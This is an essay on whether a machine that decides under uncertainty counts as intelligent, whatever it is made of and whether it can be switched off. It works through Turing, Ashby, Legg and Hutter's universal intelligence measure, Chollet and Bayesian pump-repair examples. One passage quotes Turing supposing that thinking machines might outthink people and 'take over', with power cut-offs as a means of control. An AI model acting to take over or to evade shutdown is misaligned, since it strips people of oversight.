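# Whether a machine that decides under uncertainty is intelligent, whatever it is made of and whether or not it can be switched off

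## What is being asked

Philosophers and engineers have long disagreed about whether a machine can be intelligent. One form of the disagreement concerns a machine that makes decisions under uncertainty and learns from tests. It chooses between actions whose results nobody knows for certain at the time, and the results of earlier trials change its later choices. For example, a program might recommend an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the bacterium. It weighs the chance that a drug will fail against the harm the drug may do, and its recommendations improve over a few hundred patients. One person calls the program intelligent. Another answers that it is only machinery and that someone can switch it off.

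People were already debating versions of this question in January 1952, when about 100,000 listeners heard a BBC discussion on whether calculating machines could think. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that 54 percent of the listeners the BBC polled gave the programme an A or A+. Others objected that thinking was a gift from God to man, or that a computer would never be more than a "cleverly constructed mass of metal".

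One of the four speakers was the British mathematician Alan Turing. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he had already sketched a machine much like the one in dispute. It has a memory of its past moves and a set of indexes to that memory. When it has to choose, it looks up earlier situations with similar features, finds what it did and whether the outcome was good or bad, and chooses accordingly. Where the precedents conflict, it can use a crude rule at first, such as taking the option with the most votes. A schoolmaster who knows nothing of the inner workings trains it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Learning mattered to Turing because he thought that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any given range of tests without it, but that its repeated mistakes of the same sort would still reveal that it was a machine.

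### Three marks, and two ways of using them

"Only machinery in a building with an off-switch" combines three claims: the thing is a mechanism, it is in a data centre, and someone can switch it off. The first can be true without the second or the third. A chess program on a phone needs no data centre, though its owner can turn it off. Nobody can turn off a space probe whose receiver has failed.

The first mark is also ambiguous. In everyday speech, a "mechanical" thing has moving parts or behaves in a dull and repetitive way. In logic, the word describes a kind of method. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) defines a mechanical method as one that consists of finitely many exact instructions and, if followed without error, reaches its result in finitely many steps. The person following it needs no machinery beyond paper and pencil, and no insight or ingenuity.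 This last condition covers only what that person has to supply, so it doesn't imply that nothing which works by such a method can show insight. The definition leaves open whether a whole system that works this way can be intelligent, which is the question in dispute.

People offer each mark in two ways, as proof that a thing cannot be intelligent or as evidence that it probably is not.

| Mark | As proof | As evidence |
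|---|---|---|
| Mechanised | Carrying out steps can never amount to thinking. | Looms, lifts and adding machines are mechanisms, and none of them thinks. |
| In a data centre | Intelligence belongs to a body that lives in a world, and a rack of servers has no such body. | Most of what runs in data centres is storage and routine processing. |
| Switchable off | An intelligent being keeps itself going; this thing runs at someone else's pleasure. | The things people switch off, such as lamps and pumps, are not intelligent. |

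The antibiotic program's record of good choices can't rebut any entry in the middle column, because each entry is a principle that makes the record irrelevant. Rebutting one requires attacking the principle itself, for instance by finding an intelligent thing that has the mark. Entries in the right-hand column can be weighed against the record like any other evidence. A mark *M* counts against intelligence only to the extent that it is more common among unintelligent things than among intelligent ones, which requires P(*M* | not intelligent) > P(*M* | intelligent). A mark that every machine has doesn't help distinguish clever machines from stupid ones. If the worry is only that things of this sort can usually do very little, directly testing what this one can do gives much better evidence than the mark.

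In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing thought that most doubts about machines came from generalizing from the machines people had seen. A man sees thousands of machines in his life. They are ugly, each serves one narrow purpose, and they are useless for anything slightly different, so he concludes that machines are *necessarily* like that. Turing compared him to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also attributed many of the limits to the very small storage of the machines people had met. This is a good reply to the generalization, but it gives no positive reason to think that a better machine would be intelligent. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing argument of that kind.

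### Consciousness, understanding, autonomy and moral status

Turing asked whether machines can think. This is close to asking whether they are intelligent, since the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* treats intelligence as roughly the capacity to think extensively and well. Four other properties cause more confusion, because an argument about one of them can easily be mistaken for an argument about intelligence.

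Consciousness is the most common case. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth treats intelligence as a matter of what a system can do, and consciousness as a matter of whether there is something it is like to be that system. His example is an ant that flexibly finds its way home through a desert. The ant is arguably behaving intelligently, and we can say so without knowing whether being an ant feels like anything. Seth accepts that consciousness may be useful, or even necessary, for some forms of intelligence. So the claim that a machine feels nothing is relevant to whether it is intelligent, but only when combined with an argument that the intelligence in question requires consciousness.

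Turing gave the example of an examiner testing whether a pupil understands a sonnet or has only learnt to recite it "parrot fashion". A pupil who understands it can explain that replacing "a summer's day" in the first line with "a spring day" would spoil the metre, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner can judge the pupil's understanding only from such answers. Anyone who thinks understanding is something more than giving answers this good needs to explain what else it involves.

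The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "autonomy" to mean the extent to which a device drives and controls itself. An electronic calculator has more autonomy than an abacus, because a person has to move every bead on an abacus by hand. Autonomy and intelligence don't always go together, though more autonomy may make a machine look more intelligent. Before there were electronic computers, a "computer" was a clerk who worked through sums using fixed rules, with no authority to deviate from them. Having almost no autonomy at work did not make the clerk a less intelligent person.

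Moral status concerns what others owe to a being. A mouse in pain has a claim on anyone who could stop the pain, even if the mouse reasons badly. As Seth says in *Conscious machines?*, a University of Sussex report of one of his talks, "You don't have to be smart to suffer." Intelligence can still bear on moral status, because many traditions give beings moral standing for being rational, and people might then owe something to a machine that really thinks. That gives people a motive to deny that the machine thinks, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

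"Someone can switch it off" describes, on its face, a limit on the machine's autonomy. The speaker may also mean that nobody does wrong by pressing the switch, which is a view about moral status. Neither is in itself a claim about how well the machine decides.

### Computation, electricity and the lever

Much of the support for the idea that intelligence might not depend on material comes from how computers work. Turing described a digital computer as a machine built to do whatever a rule-following clerk could do. It has a store that replaces the clerk's paper and rule book, an executive unit that carries out single operations such as adding two numbers, and a control that takes the instructions in the right order. Some instructions are conditional. For example, if a certain place in the store holds a zero, the machine goes to a specified instruction next, and otherwise it continues in order.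 Computation here means working through such instructions.

Because a computer keeps its instructions in its store, it can also hold a description of another machine and work out, step by step, what that machine would do and print. A computer is *universal* if, given enough storage and time, it can do this for any machine of the same general kind. In his BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), Turing explains that a universal computer can replace any rival design of calculating machine, but not a bulldozer or a telescope.

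Turing thought it a superstition to attach importance to the fact that computers and the nervous system are both electrical, and he used universality to argue against it. In the nineteenth century the Cambridge mathematician Charles Babbage planned a general-purpose computer, the Analytical Engine, that would have worked entirely by wheels and cards. He never completed it, and Turing estimated that it would have run about a hundred times slower than the computer then at Manchester. But it would still have been a digital computer, and all digital computers are equivalent in what they can compute, so electricity cannot be what matters. Chemistry is also at least as important as electricity in nerves, and some computers of the day stored their data as sound. Turing advised anyone looking for a real likeness between brains and computers to look for "mathematical analogies of function".

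This shows that a change of material makes no difference to what a digital computer can compute, but not that a brain is equivalent to any digital computer. *Can Digital Computers Think?* makes clear that the equivalence depends on assuming that calculation could in principle predict what a brain does, and that the computer has enough storage and speed. Turing accepted that people could reasonably challenge these assumptions. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued from quantum indeterminacy that no such prediction is possible even in theory. Seth adds that brains may depend on functions that are not computable in Turing's sense, or on continuous processes, which digital machines generally only approximate. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to reproduce a brain exactly, but less of one for the person impressed by the antibiotic program, who says only that the program decides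 well and learns.

A more practical gap is that the equivalence ignores speed. Babbage's engine might produce a sound recommendation, but only after the patient had died.

The 1950 paper also describes a machine with something like an off-switch. To illustrate a machine that moves between definite states, Turing described a wheel that clicks round by 120 degrees once a second, so that it has three positions. A lamp lights in the third. Someone can stop the wheel from outside with a lever.

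| | Wheel at 1 | Wheel at 2 | Wheel at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever off | moves to 2 | moves to 3 | moves to 1 |
| Lever on | stays at 1 | stays at 2 | stays at 3 |

In the table, the lever is an input signal. The wheel stays in place while someone pushes the lever and continues from there when they release it. The example shows that an outsider's power to stop a machine can be an ordinary part of the machine's description. It doesn't prove that a stoppable machine can be intelligent, since nobody would call the wheel intelligent. But Turing was asking whether digital computers could think, and the wheel belongs to the same broad class of machines.

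In a 1951 broadcast, Turing said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Perhaps people could keep such machines subservient, he said, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but even then they ought to feel greatly humbled as a species. This supposition in a popular talk is no argument that such machines are possible, but Turing evidently saw no contradiction in a machine that outthinks its owners and stops when they cut the power. He treated the switch as a matter of who is in control. In his other talk that year, he said there would be "no question of the machines dying" and that we should expect them to take over at some stage.

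### The claim as an argument

The first person's claim, that the antibiotic program or something like it is intelligent, comes out as follows.

1. Intelligence requires no particular material and no living body.
2. It requires no particular inner process either, nor anything else beyond the ability to do certain things.
3. To choose soundly under uncertainty, and to choose better after seeing the results of trials, over a wide range of problems, is to do enough of those things.
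4. A machine that runs a program can have this ability.
5. A machine does not lose the ability by standing in a data centre, or because someone else can switch it off.

*Therefore* a machine with this ability is intelligent, whatever its material, wherever it stands and whoever holds the switch.

To get from there to a verdict on actual systems takes one more premise:

6. Some machine now running has this ability.

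The argument is about whether deciding under uncertainty is enough for intelligence, and it allows for other kinds of intelligence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two claims that people often treat as one: that some artificial computation is thought, and that all thought is computation. Only the first matters here, so showing that some human thinking is not computation does not challenge any of the premises.

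People who hold that intelligence needs neurons, or a body that must keep itself alive, deny premise 1. Seth does not hold this view, because his biological argument is about consciousness and he defines intelligence by what a system can do. People who set a process condition deny premise 2. They require intelligent behaviour to come about in the right way inside the system, whatever its material. People who say that a program only shuffles symbols without grasping what they are about also deny premise 2. Both groups can accept all of the machine's successes and still reject the premise.

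A critic of premise 3 may agree that intelligence is a matter of ability but require more abilities than these two. The words "over a wide range of problems" are meant to exclude systems like MYCIN, an early program that diagnosed blood infections using rules its makers drew from interviews with specialists. It came close to expert skill at this task but could do nothing else. In 1842, Lady Lovelace remarked that Babbage's engine could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Her remark bears on premise 4 if it is taken to mean that a programmed machine can never learn anything its makers did not put there.

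Premise 5 is harder to deny than everyday arguments suggest. Someone who says a machine that can be switched off isn't intelligent, because an intelligent being must keep itself going, is denying premise 1 rather than premise 5. So is someone who says a data centre isn't intelligent because a rack of servers has no living body. Premise 6 is an empirical claim, and a person could accept the other five and still think that no machine has yet passed a hard enough test.

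## The view that intelligence is a matter of what a system does

The first two premises set aside a system's material and its inner workings. People who accept both usually hold a *functional definition* of intelligence, which means they define it by what a system can do, whatever it is made of and wherever it came from. By this definition, the antibiotic program has to meet the same standard as a doctor, which is to choose well. Applying that standard requires an explanation of what choosing well is. The people who have tried hardest to give one are mostly engineers and computer scientists, who wanted to build such systems and needed to know when they had succeeded.

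### Picking the right answer

W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, declined to ask what intelligence "really" is. Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He started from people's practical need for answers to their problems. Answers alone are easy to produce, because any random sequence contains all of them if it runs long enough. As an example, he took a trigonometric equation of 13 symbols, which fits into 73 binary digits. Air molecules turn left or right as they collide, and by his calculation the turns in one cubic centimetre spell out that equation more than a hundred thousand times a second.

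A doodling child might write the equation too, but would write false ones just as readily. The child learns to stop writing false ones with mathematical experience, and so becomes "not more but less productive", in Ashby's words. This is the improvement that matters. Ashby found the same thing in intelligence tests for children. A tester shows a child a toy car, a dog and a shoe, hides the dog under a cover and asks what is there. The child passes by picking the right word out of all the words there are. Ashby called this ability "appropriate selection".

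Ashby measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose Ashby knows two plumbers and decides to ring one of them, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which takes 15.6 bits because 2^15.6 is about 50,000. The secretary does far more selecting than Ashby, although both select the same plumber.

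The example was part of Ashby's answer to a critic who says that a device can select only what its designer made it select. No machine gives out more work than goes into it, yet a stoker can keep a whole factory running, because his small effort releases the energy in the coal. In the same way, a designer's small selection can set off a much larger one. Ashby had built the Homeostat, a device that tried out settings from a table of about 300,000 random combinations until its four needles came to rest at the centre. He chose where the needles should rest, but he didn't know which settings would get them there. This is enough to answer the critic, though blind trial is a very slow way to find anything.

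Ashby (1961), in *What is an intelligent machine?*, argued that neither people nor computers can select better than chance without receiving and processing information.

### A pump that may be faulty

For example, an engineer must decide whether to replace a pump that is faulty with probability 0.2. Replacing it costs 10. If she leaves it in place, a faulty pump will fail, which costs 60, while a sound one costs nothing. She can also pay 1 for a test that gives an alarm for 90 percent of faulty pumps and 10 percent of sound ones.

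The standard way to compare her options is by *expected value*, the average of an action's possible results, each weighted by its probability. All the results here are costs, so lower is better. Without the test she has two options:

- Leave the pump: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 0 = 12
- Replace the pump: 10

So she should replace it, at a cost of 10.

To find out what the test is worth, she has to work out what she would do after each result. Of 1,000 such pumps, 200 would be faulty. The test would give an alarm for 180 of these and for 80 of the 800 sound pumps, so the probability of a fault after an alarm is 180/260, or 0.69. The other 740 pumps would give no alarm, and 20 of them would be faulty, so the probability of a fault without an alarm is 20/740, or 0.027.

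This is *Bayesian updating*: changing the probability of a hypothesis by a fixed rule when new evidence arrives. In symbols, for the alarm,

P(faulty | alarm) = P(alarm | faulty) × P(faulty) / P(alarm) = 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.26 = 0.69.

She can now choose separately for each result.

| Test result | How likely | Probability of a fault | Expected cost of leaving | Cost of replacing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
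| Alarm | 0.26 | 0.69 | 41.5 | 10 | Replace |
| No alarm | 0.74 | 0.027 | 1.6 | 10 | Leave |

The expected cost of testing and then acting on the result is the price of the test, plus 10 whenever there is an alarm, plus 60 for each fault that the test misses:

1 + 0.26 × 10 + 0.02 × 60 = 1 + 2.6 + 1.2 = 4.8.

The test therefore saves 5.2, all of it from the 74 percent of pumps that do not set off an alarm. Without the test, the engineer would have replaced these too, nearly always unnecessarily. She replaces the pump after an alarm either way.

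Ashby's limit applies here too. Before the test, the engineer lacks 0.72 bits of information about the pump's condition. This is less than one bit because she already has reason to think the pump is sound. The test supplies about 0.36 bits on average, or half of what she lacks.

Some of the pumps she leaves in place will still fail, but that doesn't make leaving them a mistake. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) illustrate the difference between a good decision and a good result. Someone lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?", and the player gets the note for saying yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learnt to say yes, but doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg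 and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player could know.

### Learning the fault rate

So far the engineer has been told that the fault rate is 0.2. In practice she would have to estimate it, and her estimate should change as she sees more pumps. A common method uses a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible fault rate is. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, work like counts of the faulty and sound pumps seen so far, and its average is *a* / (*a* + *b*).

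She starts with Beta(2, 8), which gives an estimated fault rate of 2/10, or 0.2. Each faulty pump adds one to the first parameter, and each sound pump adds one to the second. She then takes apart ten more pumps of the same type and finds them all sound. Her distribution becomes Beta(2, 18), so her estimate of the fault rate falls to 2/20, or 0.1.

At the new rate, leaving an untested pump costs 0.1 × 60 = 6. An alarm now has probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and half of the alarms are false. She should still replace the pump after an alarm, because leaving it would cost 0.5 × 60 = 30. Without an alarm, the chance of a fault is only 0.01/0.82, or about 0.012, so she leaves the pump. Testing and then acting costs 1 + 0.18 × 10 + 0.01 × 60 = 3.4.

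| | Fault rate 0.2 | Fault rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave without testing | 12 | 6 |
| Replace without testing | 10 | 10 |
| Test, then act | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Saved by testing | 5.2 | 2.6 |

Without the test, her best choice is now to leave the pump rather than replace it, and the test is worth half as much as before. Leaving and replacing cost the same when the fault rate is 10/60, or one in six. Her estimate falls to exactly that after two sound pumps, so leaving becomes the better choice after the third. If she found two faulty pumps after the ten sound ones, her estimate would rise to 4/22, or 0.18, and she should go back to replacing.

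She can also learn when to stop testing. At a fault rate of *p*, testing and acting on the result costs 2 + 14*p*, while leaving the pump alone costs 60*p*. These are equal when *p* is 2/46, which is her estimate after 36 sound pumps in a row. After a 37th, testing costs more than it saves, at least if she cares only about the pump in front of her.

A clerk could do all of this with pencil and paper by following written instructions. So could a machine made of relays, the electrically operated switches of old telephone exchanges, or a program on a server. Given the same costs and counts, all three replace the pump at first and switch to leaving it after the third sound pump. Someone who holds the functional view concludes that if the clerk has decided well, so have the other two. The general form of this idea is *multiple realizability*, the claim that systems of different physical kinds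 can have the same mental capacity. The pump example supports this claim only for one small decision, and a critic could still deny that sums like these amount to a mental capacity.

### What uncertainty adds

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter quote some seventy definitions. In one, John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, calls intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He thought that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. The word "computational" limits the definition to choosing and excludes everything else that success requires. An engineer with a bigger budget will have fewer breakdowns without necessarily making better choices.

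McCarthy's definition doesn't mention uncertainty, but the AI researcher Pei Wang made it central to his. In 1995 he defined intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources".

These shortages deserve such a large role because, without them, choosing would be only calculation. If the engineer could see which pumps were faulty, she would replace only those, at an average cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and would never need to test anything or revise an estimate. If she also had unlimited computing power, she could find the best move even in chess by working through every possible game. Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion from psychologists' definitions of intelligence. Many of these stress learning and adapting, which implies that the individual doesn't fully know the environment.

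The engineer's work with the test was also calculation, and people who hold the functional view have no reason to deny it. Uncertainty changes what the calculation has to deal with. Someone with full knowledge needs only the facts in front of her, but someone without it has to decide how far to trust a test, whether more evidence is worth gathering, and when new results should replace old ones. A system can get these decisions wrong in many ways, so a more intelligent one has room to do better.

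A shortage of computing power has a similar effect. Ashby imagined a problem with a thousand components, each of which can take a hundred values. Trying every combination would take 100^1000 trials, which no machine could ever finish. If the solver can settle each component separately, 100,000 trials are enough, and at one a second they take little more than a day. So it matters a great deal whether a system can find the parts of a problem that can be solved separately. *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (Sritriratanarak and Garcia, 2023) includes speed in its account of planning for the same reason, since a system with correct knowledge and unlimited time could find the best actions by brute force.

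Legg and Hutter argue against including resource limits in the definition of intelligence. If such limits are unavoidable, they argue, there is no need to mention them. If a new kind of computing removed them, it would be strange to deny that the resulting powerful machines were intelligent. People also don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

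The disagreement is sharpest over AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, weighs each by how well it fits what has happened so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it would need unlimited computing power. It gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it wouldn't count as intelligent under Wang's definition, because it never has to work with insufficient resources. This makes little difference for the machine in dispute, since every system that anyone can build is short of both knowledge and computing power and so faces the conditions Wang describes.

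### One score for many environments

Nobody would call a system intelligent for handling one type of pump. Premise 3 requires sound choices "over a wide range of problems", and Legg and Hutter have given the most exact account of what that could mean. Their informal definition is that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn it into a formula:

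Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent. All that the formula needs to know about it is how likely it is to take each action after any given history.
- μ is an environment. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and with rewards, which are numbers that indicate how well things are going. The goal is therefore part of the environment.
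- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, as long as the total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. It is an expected value, like the engineer's 4.8, except that here higher is better.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
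- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the sum. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, a capital upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

In the pump example, the engineer is the agent. The pumps, the prices and the test make up the environment, and her rewards are higher when her costs are lower.

The weights are needed partly because E is infinite, so the environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter also use them to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula, 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, gives the same first four numbers and then 58. Test-setters count 10 as correct because they expect an intelligent person to choose the simpler rule.

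A toy version with two environments, both pumping stations, shows how the sum works. In the first station, every pump has the same fault rate. In the second, the rate depends on the pump's age and maker and on the season. Suppose the stations' complexities are 3 bits and 5 bits (real ones would be much larger), so their weights are 2^(−3) = 1/8 and 2^(−5) = 1/32. One agent is a generalist that keeps simple counts and does fairly well in both stations. The other is a specialist designed for the second station alone.

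| | Reward in simple station | Reward in complex station | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.0875 |
| Specialist | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.0438 |

The generalist scores twice as much, although the specialist is perfect at the harder job. Legg and Hutter accept the same result for IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. They rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action, usually takes the action with the best record, and tries a random one 10 percent of the time. This learner, which is close to the machine that Turing sketched in 1951, would play terrible chess. The ranking makes sense only to someone who thinks that intelligence is mainly a matter of range, as premise 3 requires.

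No one can calculate the full score, because no program can work out K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimated it by sampling. They generated random bits until these formed a complete program, ran the program as an environment, let the agent act in it, and averaged the rewards over many programs. Short programs turn up by chance more often than long ones, so simple environments automatically get more weight. Legg and Veness discarded the roughly 10 percent of programs that needed more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action.

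### Having a skill and acquiring one

An agent can also score well because its makers gave it the answers. To guard against this, the AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed, rather than how skilled it is.

The two definitions can rank the same machines differently, as two more hypothetical machines for the pumping stations show. The prepared machine starts with a good policy for each station, never changes it, and earns 0.9 in both. The learner starts with no information about pumps, but after a dozen pumps it chooses as well as the prepared machine. Its early mistakes reduce its total to 0.7 in both stations. In Legg and Hutter's sum, the prepared machine gets 0.9 × (1/8 + 1/32) = 0.141 and the learner gets 0.7 × (1/8 + 1/32)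 = 0.109. Chollet's definition ranks the learner higher because the prepared machine has not acquired any skill.

The prepared machine stays ahead when an unfamiliar third station is added. Suppose the station's complexity is 7 bits, so that its weight is 1/128. The prepared machine earns 0.1 there and the learner again earns 0.7, which brings their totals to 0.141 and 0.115 respectively. The real sum has infinitely many stations, but the weights shrink so quickly that makers who prepared a machine for enough of the simplest environments could secure most of the available score without giving it any ability to learn.

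This result is awkward for Legg and Hutter. They write, much as Chollet does, that solving a hard problem immediately shows experience more than intelligence, and that intelligence seems to lie in learning as fast as the problem allows. But they also say they don't care how an agent earns its rewards, even if it looks up answers that someone worked out beforehand, and their formula reflects this second view. They can fairly reply that slow learning loses rewards, so the formula does favour the faster of two learners that start with the same knowledge.

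Chollet's definition has its own drawback. A tester who sees only a machine's good choices can't tell whether it learnt to make them or was built to make them. The tester also has to find out what the machine's makers put in and what experience it has had, so its origins matter, though its material still doesn't.

Each definition covers half of the description of the machine in dispute. Legg and Hutter's formula is mostly about deciding well, and Chollet's definition is about learning from tests. Premise 3 would not be satisfied by a machine that learnt quickly but stopped improving while it still performed poorly, or by one that only repeated what its makers had prepared.

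### The choices built into the score

All of these measures depend on choices someone must make before measuring starts. Critics object that the result may reflect those choices more than it reflects the agent.

Goals are the simplest case. If a pump failure cost 40 instead of 60, the expected cost of leaving an untested pump would be 0.2 × 40 = 8, and the engineer should now leave it instead of replacing it, even though the pump and the evidence are the same. Whether her choice is sound depends on the costs, which somebody else may have set.

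The expected-value calculation also takes the options as given. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence*, an entry in an online reference work on cybernetics, credits Ashby with the definition "appropriate selection" but describes intelligence as a double ability. A person must draw suitable distinctions and then choose well among the things distinguished, and Ashby mostly dealt with the choosing. The engineer was given her three options: leave, replace or test. A colleague who noticed that faulty pumps run hot, and so found a free test, would show a kind of intelligence that the calculation doesn't capture. Judging an agent across a wide range of environments partly makes up for this, because an agent that never finds new distinctions will do badly in many of them.

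The choice of environments can be just as important. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so an experimenter who tests them with lights will underestimate their intelligence. Legg and Hutter try to avoid this bias by including every environment that a computer could simulate, but this is also a choice. Human brains are specialised for the information that human senses provide, and most environments in E are nothing like the world people live in. Legg and Hutter concede that humans might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms. Many readers would take this as a reason to doubt the measure.

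The least obvious choice is the *reference machine*, in effect the programming language, which determines the length of the shortest program for an environment. Legg and Veness point out that a language like Lisp, which makes lists easy to work with, gives more weight to environments with a list structure. One like Prolog, which is designed for logical rules, favours environments that follow such rules. In the toy example, suppose a different language makes the second station simpler to describe than the first, so that their complexities are swapped.

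| | First language (3 and 5 bits) | Second language (5 and 3 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.0875 | 0.6/32 + 0.4/8 = 0.0688 |
| Specialist | 0.0438 | 0.1/32 + 1.0/8 = 0.1281 |

The ranking is reversed, although both agents behave exactly as they did before.

This effect has a mathematical limit. A machine that uses one language can run a translator for the other, so a change of language can lengthen the shortest program for anything by at most the length of the translator. The limit does not prevent the reversal in the toy example, where two bits were enough to change the order. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for very capable agents, but they admit that they have found no elegant solution. Legg and Veness agree that there is no standard reference machine, and that in the worst case the choice can cause serious problems. One remedy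 they discuss is a reference machine that resembles the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. The score would then be more useful to people, but it would measure intelligence for this world in particular.

I think the objection defeats any claim that a single number measures how intelligent a system is, whoever is asking and for whatever purpose.

It weakens premise 3 much less, because that premise needs only the more modest judgement that a machine chooses well across a stated range of problems with stated goals. Some comparisons also hold however the weights are changed. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, it ranks higher in every language. But few pairs of agents can be ranked this way, and people will still disagree about how wide the range of problems must be.

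None of these choices concerns what the system is made of. Changing the goals or the language may move a machine above or below a person in the ranking, but only because it changes how much each task counts.

### Leaving out the material

Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for humans, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies, so they required a definition that isn't limited to any kind of hardware, "such as silicon or biological neurons". Sritriratanarak and Garcia want a definition that a tester can apply from the outside, by comparing a system's inputs with its outputs. Nobody could then reject a machine for not thinking the way humans do. They add, borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, that a zoologist's definition of swimming is little help in studying how submarines move. But they have trouble keeping to inputs and outputs themselves. They go on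 to describe intelligence in terms of learning, knowledge and reasoning, and they explain reasoning using a model of the world inside the system.

Some definitions of intelligence refer to what the system is made of. Legg and Hutter's collection includes two psychologists whose definitions do this: Hans Eysenck, who used "Intelligence A" for the biological basis of mental ability (the anatomy and physiology of the brain), and J. Peterson, who called intelligence a biological mechanism. Legg and Hutter built their own definition mainly from ten others that they thought shared a similar perspective. This is a reasonable way to develop an idea, but it means that how experts use the word can't settle whether material belongs in the definition.

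One good argument for the functional view concerns what the word "intelligent" is useful for. Someone deciding whether to put a person or a machine in charge of a batch of pumps wants to know how well each candidate chooses and how quickly it learns. Once that is clear across a wide enough range of situations, knowing what the candidates are made of adds little. Material may still be useful evidence when a candidate's record is short, because people have long experience of what human brains can do.

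The second argument is that putting neurons into the definition would only change the word used in the question. The clerk, the relay machine and the server would still share an ability to choose well and learn from results. People would need a new word for that ability, and they could ask everything about it that they now ask about intelligence. The critic would have restricted the word "intelligence" to things with neurons without showing that the machine lacks anything.

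These arguments have most force for people with practical aims. Legg and Hutter say they want to build powerful and flexible machines, and for that purpose what matters is how well something works. A person who wonders whether any thinking lies behind the machine's choices can't get an answer from a definition that leaves the matter out. In the pump example, the decisions stay the same when the material changes, so anyone who thinks that the clerk is intelligent and the server is not has to identify another difference between them and explain why intelligence depends on it.

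## Whether good decisions are enough

One such difference could be how the choices are made. People who set a process condition agree that a relay machine or a server could be intelligent, but deny that choosing well is enough to make it so. They come to this view because some very simple things seem to meet the functional standard too easily, and because one enormous imaginary machine meets it perfectly but seems stupid to nearly everyone.

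### Three simple deciders

A room thermostat turns the furnace on when its sensor reads below a set temperature, yet people readily describe it in mental terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing John McCarthy, gives the example of someone holding dry ice next to the sensor. The thermostat "takes" the room to be colder than it is and turns the furnace on by mistake. It picks one of two actions based on a reading that may be wrong, so in a thin sense it decides under uncertainty.

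A controller that filters out noise does this in a fuller sense. Suppose the target is 20 degrees, the controller's current estimate is 19, and its unreliable sensor now reads 21. A plain thermostat would turn the furnace off. The controller weighs the reading against the estimate. If the variance (the average squared error) is 1 for the estimate and 4 for the sensor, the reading gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the new estimate is

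19 + 0.2 × (21 − 19) = 19.4.

The furnace stays on. In a room at a constant temperature, the sensor would have to read 21 five times in a row to push the estimate above 20. If the errors follow a bell curve, this way of estimating is exactly Bayesian updating, the rule the engineer applied to her pumps.

The third case is a living thing, the gut bacterium *E. coli*. It swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it facing in a random new direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of a nutrient has been rising, so on average it drifts towards food. But molecules reach its receptors at random. If it catches an average of 100 in one second, and 105 in the next because it is swimming the right way, the second count will be higher only about 64 percent of the time. Comparing two periods of four seconds would raise this to about 76 percent, but the bacterium would then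 be steering by older information, a trade-off between accuracy and delay that any such creature faces.

If choosing soundly under uncertainty is intelligence, all three seem to qualify. One reply is to accept this and add that intelligence comes in degrees. McCarthy's definition allowed for degrees, and Legg and Hutter's measure can give a low score to almost anything. Rodney Brooks, who builds robots with simple abilities for unrestricted surroundings, has written of "bacteria level intelligence", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

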